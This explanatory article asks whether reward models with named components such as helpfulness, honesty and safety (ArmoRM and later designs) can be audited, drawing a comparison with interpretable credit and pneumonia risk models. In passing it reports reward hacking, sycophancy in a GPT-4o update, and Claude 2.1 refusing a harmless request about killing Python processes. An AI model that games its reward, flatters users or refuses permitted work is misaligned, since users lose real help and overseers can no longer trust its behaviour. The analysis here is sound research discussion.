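# Do Named Reward Components Make a Reward Model Auditable?

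## What is a reward model, and what would auditing one involve?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, with higher numbers standing for better answers. Developers use these numbers to train large language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores. Researchers call this language model the policy.

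Some prompts don't need a reward model because a program can check the answer directly, as with a sum. Many others have no correct answer to check against. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and both wrote presentable poems. The reward model stands in for the people who would otherwise have to judge every answer of this kind.

Most reward models return a single number with no explanation. Some split the number into components with names such as helpfulness, honesty and safety, and their designers argue that people can then inspect what the training rewards. How much an outsider could check this way depends on where the component scores come from.

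### Training on preference pairs

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one that an annotator preferred. These labels are less definitive than they look because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, annotators judge under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

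To get from pairs to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the formula converts to a probability of about 0.82 that a judge prefers A. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5.

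Training tries to minimize a quantity called the loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. In this example, the loss is about 0.20 if the annotator chose A. If the annotator chose B, it is about 1.70, and training adjusts the network's parameters to raise B's score relative to A's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this process over a large set of pairs as logistic regression on score differences.

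The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 0.82. An auditor therefore learns almost nothing from a final score of 2.0 without the score of another answer to the same prompt. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on pairs kept out of training, its calibration (whether predictions of 82 percent come true 82 percent of the time) and its downstream results, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

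### What developers do with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In one of Lambert's worked examples, four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the user gets the first. Rejection sampling is similar, but developers then fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers, often after drawing 10 to 30 or more candidates for each prompt.

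In reinforcement learning proper, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\text{reward} = r - \lambda \cdot \text{KL}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the policy before this stage of training. The constant λ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

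The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the real goal, so a policy can earn more reward while getting worse at the real task. Lambert describes the usual pattern, in which the training reward keeps climbing while the quality of the answers peaks and then declines. The policy does get better at earning an imperfect score, unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples. Reward hacking is the common name for earning a high reward in ways that do not serve what the reward was meant to measure. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of repetitive or formulaic answers.

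Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness, usually in a milder form. Its divergence from the original policy is about log n − (n − 1)/n, so Zhang and colleagues had to raise n from 1 to 405 to increase the divergence from 0 to 5. Reinforcement learning commonly diverges much further. Both methods search for answers with high scores, so they also find answers that score highly by mistake.

### The three parts

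A reward model with named components has three parts. The feature extractor, a large language model without its usual output layer, turns the prompt and answer into an internal state, which is a long list of unlabeled numbers. The heads are small output layers that each compute one component as a weighted sum of those numbers. A combining layer merges the components into the final score. An ordinary reward model has the same feature extractor but only one head, so it needs no combining layer.

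In symbols, with h for the internal state, w for the weights inside a head and g for the weights in the combining layer:

$$h = f(\text{prompt}, \text{answer}), \qquad r_k = w_k \cdot h, \qquad R = \sum_k g_k \, r_k$$

Suppose an answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.6 for honesty and 0.9 for safety, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The final score is 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.76, which anyone can check by hand. Checking where the 0.6 for honesty came from is harder, because it depends on everything the feature extractor did with the text. The weights may also come from a network. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model in which a gating network sets the weights separately for each prompt.

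The heads are also not fully independent, despite their separate names, because they all work from the same internal state. Zhang and colleagues trained one head on preference pairs and a second on ratings of several named attributes, using a shared extractor, and found that training each head improved the other. For an auditor, this means that a component's behaviour can depend on training data unrelated to its name.

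### Interpretable and auditable

Wang and colleagues use an example to argue for named components. If a reward model shows that 40 percent of a high score comes from helpfulness and 60 percent from length, people can see that it is biased towards long answers and correct it. They argue that interpretability lets humans verify whether the model's internal decision process resembles their own. *IR³* (2026) breaks the reward into contributions from features of the internal state and calls the result a "human-auditable breakdown". Both papers treat a breakdown that people can read as one they can check, but these are different properties.

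Here, a model is interpretable if a person can follow its parts. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls one version of this "decomposability", meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton adds that the inputs must be interpretable too, which rules out some models built on anonymous or heavily engineered features. A combining layer appears to meet this condition because its inputs have names, but the heads do not, because their inputs are the unlabelled numbers of the internal state. Even when the inputs are clear, the weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination may suggest that it raises or lowers the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

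A model is auditable, with respect to some claim, if someone other than the builder can test that claim and could find it false. The tester should be independent because third parties have good reason to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts it. Banks similarly have people independent of the developers validate their credit models. The requirement that the test could find the claim false comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear. Lipton also holds that an explanation is useful to a person affected by a decision if it rests on falsifiable propositions and leaves some way to contest them.

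Neither property guarantees the other. Suppose a developer states that its completely opaque reward model agrees with annotators on 90 percent of new pairs. An outsider who can submit pairs and see the scores can test that claim without understanding anything about the network. Now suppose another model displays a bar for honesty beside every answer, but its developer never states what the bar should track and lets nobody else submit answers. People can read the bar, but they have no claim to refute. The 2020 report warns of roughly this danger when it notes that interpretability without enough rigour could serve "unjustified trust".

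### Five claims to test

The claim "This model rewards helpfulness, honesty and safety" is too vague to test directly. Financial auditors have the same problem with the claim that a company's accounts present its position fairly. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, divides that claim into assertions such as existence, completeness and valuation. Evidence for one assertion may be useless for another. For example, counting the crates in a warehouse shows that the stock exists, but not whether the company kept a debt off its books.

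The statement about the reward model comes apart into five claims:

1. Arithmetic: the final score is the stated combination of the parts.
2. Naming: each part measures what its name says.
3. Weighting: the parts count as much as the developer states.
4. Completeness: nothing unnamed moves the score.
5. Outcome: a policy trained on the score behaves as the names suggest.

The arithmetic claim would be false if the running code subtracted an undocumented penalty for long answers, or if the score came from a different model. A customer who buys scores over the internet sees only a number and has to trust the provider about how it was produced. *VRMaaS* (2026) examines how an auditor could confirm, in this case, that a score came from the declared weights and numerical settings while the full model stays private.

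The naming claim is about construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is named after. The claim would be false if the honesty component went up whenever an answer sounded confident. The labels are an obvious possible cause, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A head could reproduce such labels perfectly and still not measure honesty.

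A component's stated weight can differ from its actual influence. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.5 but nearly every answer scores between 0.90 and 0.92 on it, while helpfulness has a weight of 0.3 and scores from 0 to 1. Safety can then shift the final score by 0.01 and helpfulness by 0.3. Since only differences between answers matter, helpfulness determines almost every comparison. A component's influence can also change when developers add another reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more eager to please. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. This case involves separate reward signals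 in one training run, which are more loosely connected than the components of a single reward model, but the same question about relative weight applies.

The completeness claim would be false if an answer could gain points by repeating certain rare words, a quirk Lambert reports from real training runs. No developer lists "rare words" as a component. The arithmetic could still be perfect, because every contribution to the sum comes from a named head and the unnamed influence is already included in that head's score. The naming could also be fairly good, since a helpfulness component can track helpfulness closely across ordinary answers and still respond to those rare words. Completeness differs from the arithmetic and naming claims because it is a claim that something is absent. Brundage and colleagues use "completeness problem" for a similar difficulty in auditing whole companies, where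 an auditor must confirm that nothing material has been left out.

The outcome claim is about the policy, and it would be false if training on a score that includes safety produced a model that refuses harmless requests. In late 2023, a user asked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 how to kill all the Python processes on a server, a routine maintenance task, and the model apologised and declined to help with harming processes. Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone for such refusals, because developers' instructions to the deployed model and their choices about training data also play a part. An auditor who finds bad behaviour in a policy still has to work out how much of it came from the reward.

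Good results for the separate pieces are also not enough to establish the outcome claim. OpenAI reports that each change in the GPT-4o update looked beneficial by itself, that its offline evaluations generally looked good, and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

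## How is a reward model with named components built?

Researchers studying named components keep returning to ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model). Wang and colleagues built it in 2024 from a network that had already learned from preference pairs. They fitted 19 named heads to this network and then trained a gating network to weight them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) includes ArmoRM among its five test models.

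An absolute rating is a score for a single answer, such as 4 out of 5 for honesty. Wang and colleagues wanted to train on absolute ratings because preference pairs lose information. A pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Absolute ratings also provide the named components, since annotators can rate honesty and helpfulness separately.

### Fitting the heads

The feature extractor comes from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B, Meta's open eight-billion-parameter language model. Wang and colleagues froze the extractor, so later training could not change the internal state. Preference pairs had already shaped that state before any head learned to predict a named component.

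They fitted the heads by linear regression, which looks for the weights w that bring the predicted ratings closest to the real ones:

$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}\, \lVert w^{\top} f(\text{prompt}, \text{answer}) - r \rVert^2$$

Here f is the internal state at the last token (word or word fragment) of the answer, r is the list of ratings for that answer, and 𝔼 is the average over the training examples. If a head predicts 0.7 for honesty and the rating was 0.9, honesty adds 0.04 to the loss. Because the extractor was frozen, the team could compute every internal state once, save the results, and run the regression on an ordinary processor.

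The ratings come from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples in total. HelpSteer supplies ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraFeedback supplies an overall score and ratings for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and, again, helpfulness. Five heads predict ratings of code for qualities such as style and readability, one predicts a safety rating, and the other three predict general grades from three other datasets.

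HelpSteer grades run from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback grades from 1 to 10, so Wang and colleagues rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1. Each example has ratings only from its own dataset, and the loss omits the missing ones. As a result, the safety head learned from 30,000 examples labeled safe or unsafe, and the honesty head from UltraFeedback alone.

ArmoRM has two separate helpfulness heads because the ratings came from different judges following different instructions. HelpSteer's ratings came from 200 people in the United States, and UltraFeedback's came from GPT-4. ArmoRM's honesty head was trained on UltraFeedback, so its score is a prediction of how GPT-4 would have graded the answer for honesty.

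### Weighting the heads

Wang and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid. They wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt could easily trigger a dangerous answer, and much less when a user needed help with maths. Their gating network, a small network with three hidden layers, takes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 weights. Its last step makes the weights non-negative and makes them add up to one. The answer is not part of the network's input, so two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights.

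Length caused a further problem. Most of the components correlated strongly with verbosity, and a sum with non-negative weights would inherit that bias. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each component:

$$r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k \, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They choose each λ so that, across UltraFeedback, ranking answers by the corrected component reveals nothing on average about their ranking by verbosity. On other data, some correlation may remain. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected components:

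$$R = \sum_k g_k(\text{prompt}) \, r'_k$$

The gating network learned from about a million preference pairs while the extractor and heads stayed frozen. Training used the Bradley–Terry loss, after multiplying the final scores by an adjustable constant β. The ratings lie between 0 and 1, so differences between answers are small. Without β, a difference of 0.1 would give the higher-scoring answer only a 0.52 probability of being preferred. The network learned the component weights that best predicted the annotators' choices, and no annotator specified how much safety should count for a given prompt.

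### A worked example

A smaller, hypothetical model has three components, helpfulness, safety and verbosity. A user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is one sentence long, and Answer B gives the same advice but adds four paragraphs about food storage. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for this prompt | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
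| λ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Answer A, raw | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Answer A, corrected | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Answer B, raw | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Answer B, corrected | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0 |

For example, A's corrected helpfulness is 0.70 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.58. Verbosity needs a λ of 1 because the only way to remove its correlation with itself is to subtract all of it. The final scores are:

$$R_A = 0.6 \times 0.58 + 0.3 \times 0.87 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.609$$

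$$R_B = 0.6 \times 0.48 + 0.3 \times 0.82 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.534$$

Answer A wins by 0.075. If β were 20, the scaled difference would be 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82 that a judge prefers A. Without the correction, A would have scored 0.72 and B, the longer answer, would have won with 0.83.

The same calculation fits on one line if all the verbosity terms are collected:

$$R = 0.6 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.3 \times \text{safety} - 0.27 \times \text{verbosity}$$

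Verbosity has a positive weight in the table but a negative coefficient here, because the correction also subtracts it from the other components. The same thing happens in the real model, as shown by an example in ArmoRM's model card, the page that accompanies the download. For a request for synonyms of "beautiful", the three coefficients largest in magnitude are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. Code complexity is an odd component to matter most for a question about synonyms, but the sample code includes a line that confirms the arithmetic.

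### What the benchmark tested

Wang and colleagues evaluated ArmoRM on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better answer in a pair the higher score. ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the plain Bradley–Terry model that had supplied its feature extractor. Most of the gain came from reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and a set of difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1). ArmoRM was slightly worse on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4).

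The extra 5.4 points may not come from the names. ArmoRM also learned from hundreds of thousands of ratings, and the paper doesn't compare it with a model that used the same ratings without separate heads. The paper also doesn't test fixed weights in place of the gating network.

The bigger limitation for an auditor is that RewardBench tests only the final score. ArmoRM's 92.2 in the safety category means that its final score usually ranked answers correctly on safety prompts, but the safety head could have performed badly while other heads made up for it. The model card comes closest to checking single heads, with a demonstration on one answer. On HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4, the heads predicted about 2.8 for helpfulness (the real rating was 3), 2.9 for correctness (3), 3.5 for coherence (4), 1.4 for complexity (2) and 1.3 for verbosity (2). Tests of single heads on many answers came later.

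### A harder benchmark and newer models

RewardBench soon stopped separating good reward models from better ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on seven newer benchmarks.

Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most categories, the reward model has to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing earns 25 percent instead of 50. The six categories are factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. The ties category uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer without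 strongly favouring one colour. Scores are about 20 points lower on average than on the first benchmark. ICLR lists the paper as *RewardEval*.

ArmoRM's score dropped by more than the average. Liu and colleagues report 90.4 on the first benchmark, averaged slightly differently, and 66.5 on the second. The table compares ArmoRM with other reward models of about eight billion parameters and includes both figures where papers disagree slightly.

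| Reward model | Named components | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (2024) | 19, with a gating network | 65.4 to 66.5 |
| Multi-Head ProbeRM (2026) | 5, with equal weights | 69.5 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (2024) | none | 71.5 to 71.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | none | 84.1 |

The best model in the table is a plain Bradley–Terry model, so a reward model can reach high accuracy without named components. Liu and colleagues trained it on 26 million carefully selected preference pairs and attribute its success to the quality and quantity of that data. Its lead over ArmoRM does not show that named components hurt accuracy, because ArmoRM had far less data and an older base network.

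Differences in training data also explain much of the variation among models with named components. Zhang and colleagues train an ordinary preference head alongside the named ones. With a gating network like ArmoRM's, their 8B model matched ArmoRM's 90.4 on RewardBench using 20,000 rated examples and 80,000 pairs. In one of their comparisons, a 7B model trained only on ratings scored 66.0, while the same network scored 79.9 when also trained on pairs. This supports ArmoRM's choice to start from a network already trained on preferences.

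The most recent design drops the gating network. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3, an open language model, on about 95,000 preference pairs, froze it, and then fitted five heads named accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. Two other language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, graded 18,800 answers from 1 to 5 on each quality, and each head learned to predict the average of the two grades for its quality. The final score is the mean of the five heads, so an auditor knows that each head has a weight of one fifth on every prompt.

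This team also ran the comparison that the ArmoRM paper lacks. On an average of four benchmarks, their 8B model scored 68.06, while the plain Bradley–Terry model from the first stage scored 62.46. A single head trained on the same internal states to predict the mean of the five grades scored 66.98. So most of the gain did not require separate heads. Splitting the grade into five added only about 1.1 points in the 8B model and 0.17 in the 4B version.

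Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses that matter for an audit. First, a language model derived the criteria behind the five names from just 70 preference pairs on general topics. Second, GPT-6.1-Sol is a closed commercial model, so outsiders cannot audit its grades, or reproduce them once the company changes the model.

### The concept bottleneck reward model

In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) object that ArmoRM repeats some concepts, that its ratings are unevenly spread across datasets, and that the ArmoRM paper never evaluates individual concepts. They also worry that its feature extractor had already been trained on the same preference data. Their alternative is based on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts people can understand and then predict the final label from those concepts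 alone.

The ten concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. A judge based on GPT-4o compared pairs of answers from UltraFeedback on each concept. It gave 0 if the first answer was clearly better, 1 if the second was, or a number in between. Every pair has a label for every concept, whereas each of ArmoRM's examples has only a few of the 19 ratings.

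The model predicts a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) for each concept instead of a single number, so each score includes a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the honesty score for answer A has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.03, and the score for B has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.06. The difference has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.09, which gives A about a 75 percent chance of being the more honest answer. As in ArmoRM, a second small network sets the weights from the prompt alone, and the reward is the weighted sum of the concept scores. Unlike ArmoRM's weights, these can be negative and need not add up to one.

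ArmoRM's heads were fully trained before its gating network, but Laguna and colleagues train the concept scores and the weights together. Half of the loss comes from predicting the concept labels and half from predicting the overall preference. The preference labels can therefore influence the concept scores as well as the weights, which might make a score match its name less closely.

Having people provide all ten labels for every pair would be expensive, so the model selects which labels to request. Each label covers one concept for one pair, answering a question such as "Which of these two answers is more honest?" The most successful method estimates how much the model would learn from each label. It draws several plausible versions of the model and looks for questions on which their predictions are confident but conflicting. If one version gives answer A a 95 percent chance of being more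 honest and another gives it 5 percent, the label will show which version is wrong. If both give 50 percent, the question may be a close call, and the model would learn little from the label.

In repeated runs, this method improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than collecting labels at random. All the methods predicted the overall preference about equally well. The advantage depended on the underlying language model. The main experiments used Llama-2 7B, which came out before UltraFeedback. With Llama-3 8B, whose training data may have included UltraFeedback, extra concept labels brought little or no improvement.

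Two choices limit what an auditor can learn from these results. Concept accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4o, and the experiment did not check GPT-4o against people. Laguna and colleagues also calculated the overall preference labels as a linear combination of the ten concept ratings, rather than collecting them from people, to keep the final reward interpretable. Nothing outside the ten concepts could therefore affect which answer was preferred. The experiment provides no evidence for the completeness claim because it could not have revealed a missing concept.

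### What the designers want the names for

Wang and colleagues hope that named components will help prevent reward hacking and let people both inspect and steer a reward model. In their example, a score is 40 percent helpfulness and 60 percent length, and the developer would adjust the model so that only helpfulness counts.

This works only if the helpfulness score doesn't itself depend on response length, and the paper's finding that most components correlated with verbosity suggests that it often does. In the rice example, if a developer puts all the weight on helpfulness, B wins on the raw scores (0.80 against 0.70), but A wins on the corrected ones (0.58 against 0.48).

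The percentages depend on how the developer groups the terms. If the developer leaves the length correction inside each component, A's score of 0.609 is 57 percent helpfulness and 43 percent safety. If the developer lists that correction separately as verbosity, the same score is 69 percent helpfulness, 44 percent safety and minus 13 percent verbosity. Both breakdowns are correct, so a developer who publishes one needs to say which it is.

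Laguna and colleagues want to learn which factors drive people's preferences, and to make reward models easier to diagnose, refine and trust. They describe their model as a step towards more "auditable" reward models. Wang, Wu and colleagues have the more practical aim of helping developers find specific errors. A fluent but inaccurate answer and a correct but incomplete one can receive similar overall scores, but their separate scores for accuracy and coverage should differ.

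These uses are plausible, but neither the ArmoRM paper nor the concept bottleneck paper describes an experiment in which a person used the components to find or fix a fault in a reward model.

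## What can be checked in an additive credit or clinical risk score?

Hospitals and lenders used additive scores, which sum separate named contributions, long before anyone trained a reward model. In medicine, people once found a serious fault by reading those contributions. ArmoRM's last step has the same additive form, so the comparison shows how much of the checking depends on the sum and how much on what goes into it.

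### Generalized additive models

The standard version is the generalized additive model, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed in the 1980s. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, such as death or default on a loan, it has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_m(x_m)$$

The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when p is 50 percent and about 2.2 when p is 90 percent. Each x is one input, and each f is a shape function that converts that input's value into points. In ordinary logistic regression, every shape function is a straight line. Here, a shape function can bend or jump to fit the data.

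Suppose a model of death from pneumonia starts at −3, adds 0.8 points because the patient is 70, and subtracts 0.2 for normal blood pressure. The sum is −2.4, or a risk of about 8 percent. If the model subtracts 0.3 points for age 50, the sum for a 50-year-old with the same blood pressure is −3.5, or a risk of about 3 percent. The difference between the points for the two ages is always 1.1, whatever the patients' other inputs. One graph of points against age therefore shows the full effect of age in this model, and a model with 23 inputs needs 23 graphs. Some versions add terms for a few pairs of inputs, and each pair needs a coloured grid instead of a curve.

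Anyone with the graphs can recompute a score by hand, and the height of each curve shows how much its input can change the score. The graphs describe the model, and two equally accurate additive models can have different graphs for the same data.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, a group of American institutions compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another method produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

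Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they worked out why the rule linked it to lower risk. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule described the records correctly, but using it to decide admissions could have killed people, because hospitals would have sent home patients whose low risk depended on intensive care. The researchers decided against using the neural network on real patients because it had learned from the same records, and nobody could see whether it contained this rule or others like it.

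Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They trained a generalized additive model, with added terms for some pairs of features, on 14,199 pneumonia patients, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. This time the effect had its own term, which an expert could set to zero or redraw by hand without changing the rest of the model.

The fault was easy to see partly because the model had a separate term for asthma. In a neural network, the effect of asthma may be spread over thousands of parameters and depend on every other fact about the patient. "Asthma" also had a meaning independent of the model, since a doctor had entered it in the patient's record. When the sign of the term looked wrong, people could look for the explanation in the hospital instead of questioning what the term represented. Readers also knew what sign to expect.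 If the same fault had affected an obscure laboratory value, the graph would have been just as clear, but quite possibly nobody would have objected.

Editing the term is also more precise than deleting asthma from the data and retraining, because other inputs that often accompany asthma could then pick up part of its effect. If asthma appears in no pair term, setting its term to zero changes the score of every patient with asthma by the same number of points and leaves all other scores unchanged.

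### The two-layer credit model

In 2018, the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), the company behind the best-known American credit scores, publicly challenged researchers to build a model that predicts loan default and to explain its predictions. It released anonymized records of about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines, each with 23 features from credit bureaus. About half of the borrowers had defaulted, which meant falling at least 90 days behind on payments at any point in two years.

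Most entrants built a black box, a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow, and then explained it with a second, simpler model. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, entered a model with nothing hidden. They based it on traditional credit scores, which group related features into named subscales. FICO's scores have five such groups, with payment history counting for 35 percent and amounts owed for 30 percent. FICO publishes these percentages but keeps the calculation secret, so borrowers cannot recompute their scores.

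Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe the finished model in full. They divided the 23 features by hand into ten subscales of one to four features each. For instance, one subscale called Trade Open Time contains the age of the oldest account, the age of the newest and the average age ("trade" is the bureaus' word for an account). Each subscale produces its own probability of default:

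$$r_k = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{subscale } k} f_j(x_j)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The second layer combines the ten probabilities into the final one:

$$r = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \alpha_k \, r_k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0$$

The f's are shape functions made of steps, the b's are constants, and the α's are the subscale weights. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

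One of the features is the external risk estimate, itself a summary of other risk markers from an outside source. A higher estimate means a safer borrower. The model gives points for each condition that an applicant meets:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Estimate below 64 | 0.782 |
| Estimate below 71 | 0.748 |
| Estimate below 76 | 0.595 |
| Estimate below 81 | 0.768 |
| Estimate on record | −1.094 |

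An applicant with an estimate of 33 meets all five conditions and gets 1.799 points. An applicant at 68 fails only the first condition and gets 1.017, while anyone at 81 or above gets −1.094. FICO had asked for monotonicity, meaning that the predicted risk may move in only one direction as certain features increase. The steps guarantee this because training forbids negative points for the four thresholds, so a worse estimate can never result in fewer points. The −1.094 can be negative because it applies equally to everyone with an estimate on record.

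In the published example, this subscale gives a default risk of 81.9 percent, which corresponds to 1.799 points plus a constant of about −0.29. The second layer multiplies 0.819 by the subscale's weight and adds the result to those from the other nine subscales.

Since r can't exceed 1, each subscale can add at most its weight to the final log-odds, so an auditor who has the ten weights knows the upper limit of each subscale's influence. The actual influence may be lower if applicants' probabilities all fall in a narrow range, as with a safety component that hardly varies between answers. The weights are also the same for every applicant.

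Each subscale passes its sum through σ, so the model is not quite a generalized additive model in its 23 features. The effect of one feature on the final log-odds depends on the other features in the same subscale, but not on features in other subscales. To work out how an applicant's late payments affect the log-odds, a reader needs the four delinquency features but not the age of the accounts.

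### Accuracy

The usual measure for a credit model is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Across ten test splits, Chen and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.806 for their model and 0.800 for an ordinary two-layer neural network with the same step inputs. The results varied by about 0.025 between splits, so the two models are best treated as tied.

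The neural network is an unusually direct comparison because it has nearly the same form as the additive model. The main differences are that it connects every input to every unit in its first layer and has no monotonicity constraints. Limiting those connections and adding the constraints did not measurably reduce performance on this data.

Most of the accuracy seems to come from the steps. The same neural network scored only 0.750 on the original features, and logistic regression scored 0.771 on those features and 0.801 on the steps. The subscales made almost no difference to accuracy, since an additive model without them scored 0.805, but they give a reviewer something extra to test. Each subscale was trained to predict default on its own, so a bank can take the borrowers to whom the delinquency subscale gave an 80 percent chance of default and count how many defaulted.

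### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a Duke computer scientist who worked on both credit papers, made the best-known general argument for models like this one in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that decisions about loans, medical treatment and criminal sentences call for models that are interpretable by construction, and that explaining a black box afterwards is a poor substitute.

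If a simple explanation matched a black-box model in every case, a lender could use the explanation as the model and discard the black box. If it does not always match, it is wrong about some people, and readers can't tell which ones. Even an explanation that correctly predicts the model's decision may give a reason the model did not use. Chen and colleagues describe an applicant who is told that the loan was denied because of too many open accounts, although the same model approved someone else with just as many. The 2021 paper gives an example from consumer credit reports, where people can find praise for using little credit followed by a warning that they have too few accounts.

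Rudin argues that black boxes are often not much more accurate on structured data with meaningful features, and the FICO result is one of the clearest examples. If black boxes were much more accurate, the points above would not settle the matter. People can also catch a typing error in an input if they can see what it did to the score. After an economic shock, a past default may no longer mean what it used to, and Chen and colleagues point out that a lender can adjust for this only if it knows what each feature contributes.

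Lenders may have good commercial reasons to refuse. The 2018 paper concedes that FICO might prefer a "secret sauce", and that the model perhaps served FICO's customers better than it served FICO. A second worry is that people who know the formula will game it. The 2021 paper replies that a properly built credit score leaves nothing to game, because whatever raises the score should also lower the risk. This seems too strong, because an input can predict an outcome without causing it. Asthma predicted a lower risk from pneumonia, but acquiring asthma makes nobody safer from it. The reply holds only for inputs that make a borrower more likely to repay.

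The most important limit on applying the credit result to reward models is the features. Chen and colleagues explain in the 2018 paper that they could build an interpretable model because each of the 23 features was already interpretable, so the algorithm did not have to construct its own representation of the data. Rudin also applies the argument to other kinds of data, and has worked on image classifiers whose decisions are explained by similar patches in training images, but a network still determines which patches count as similar. A chatbot's answer also has no agreed set of measurements like those 23 features, so a result about credit files is weak evidence that an equally transparent model could judge the answer as well as a network does.

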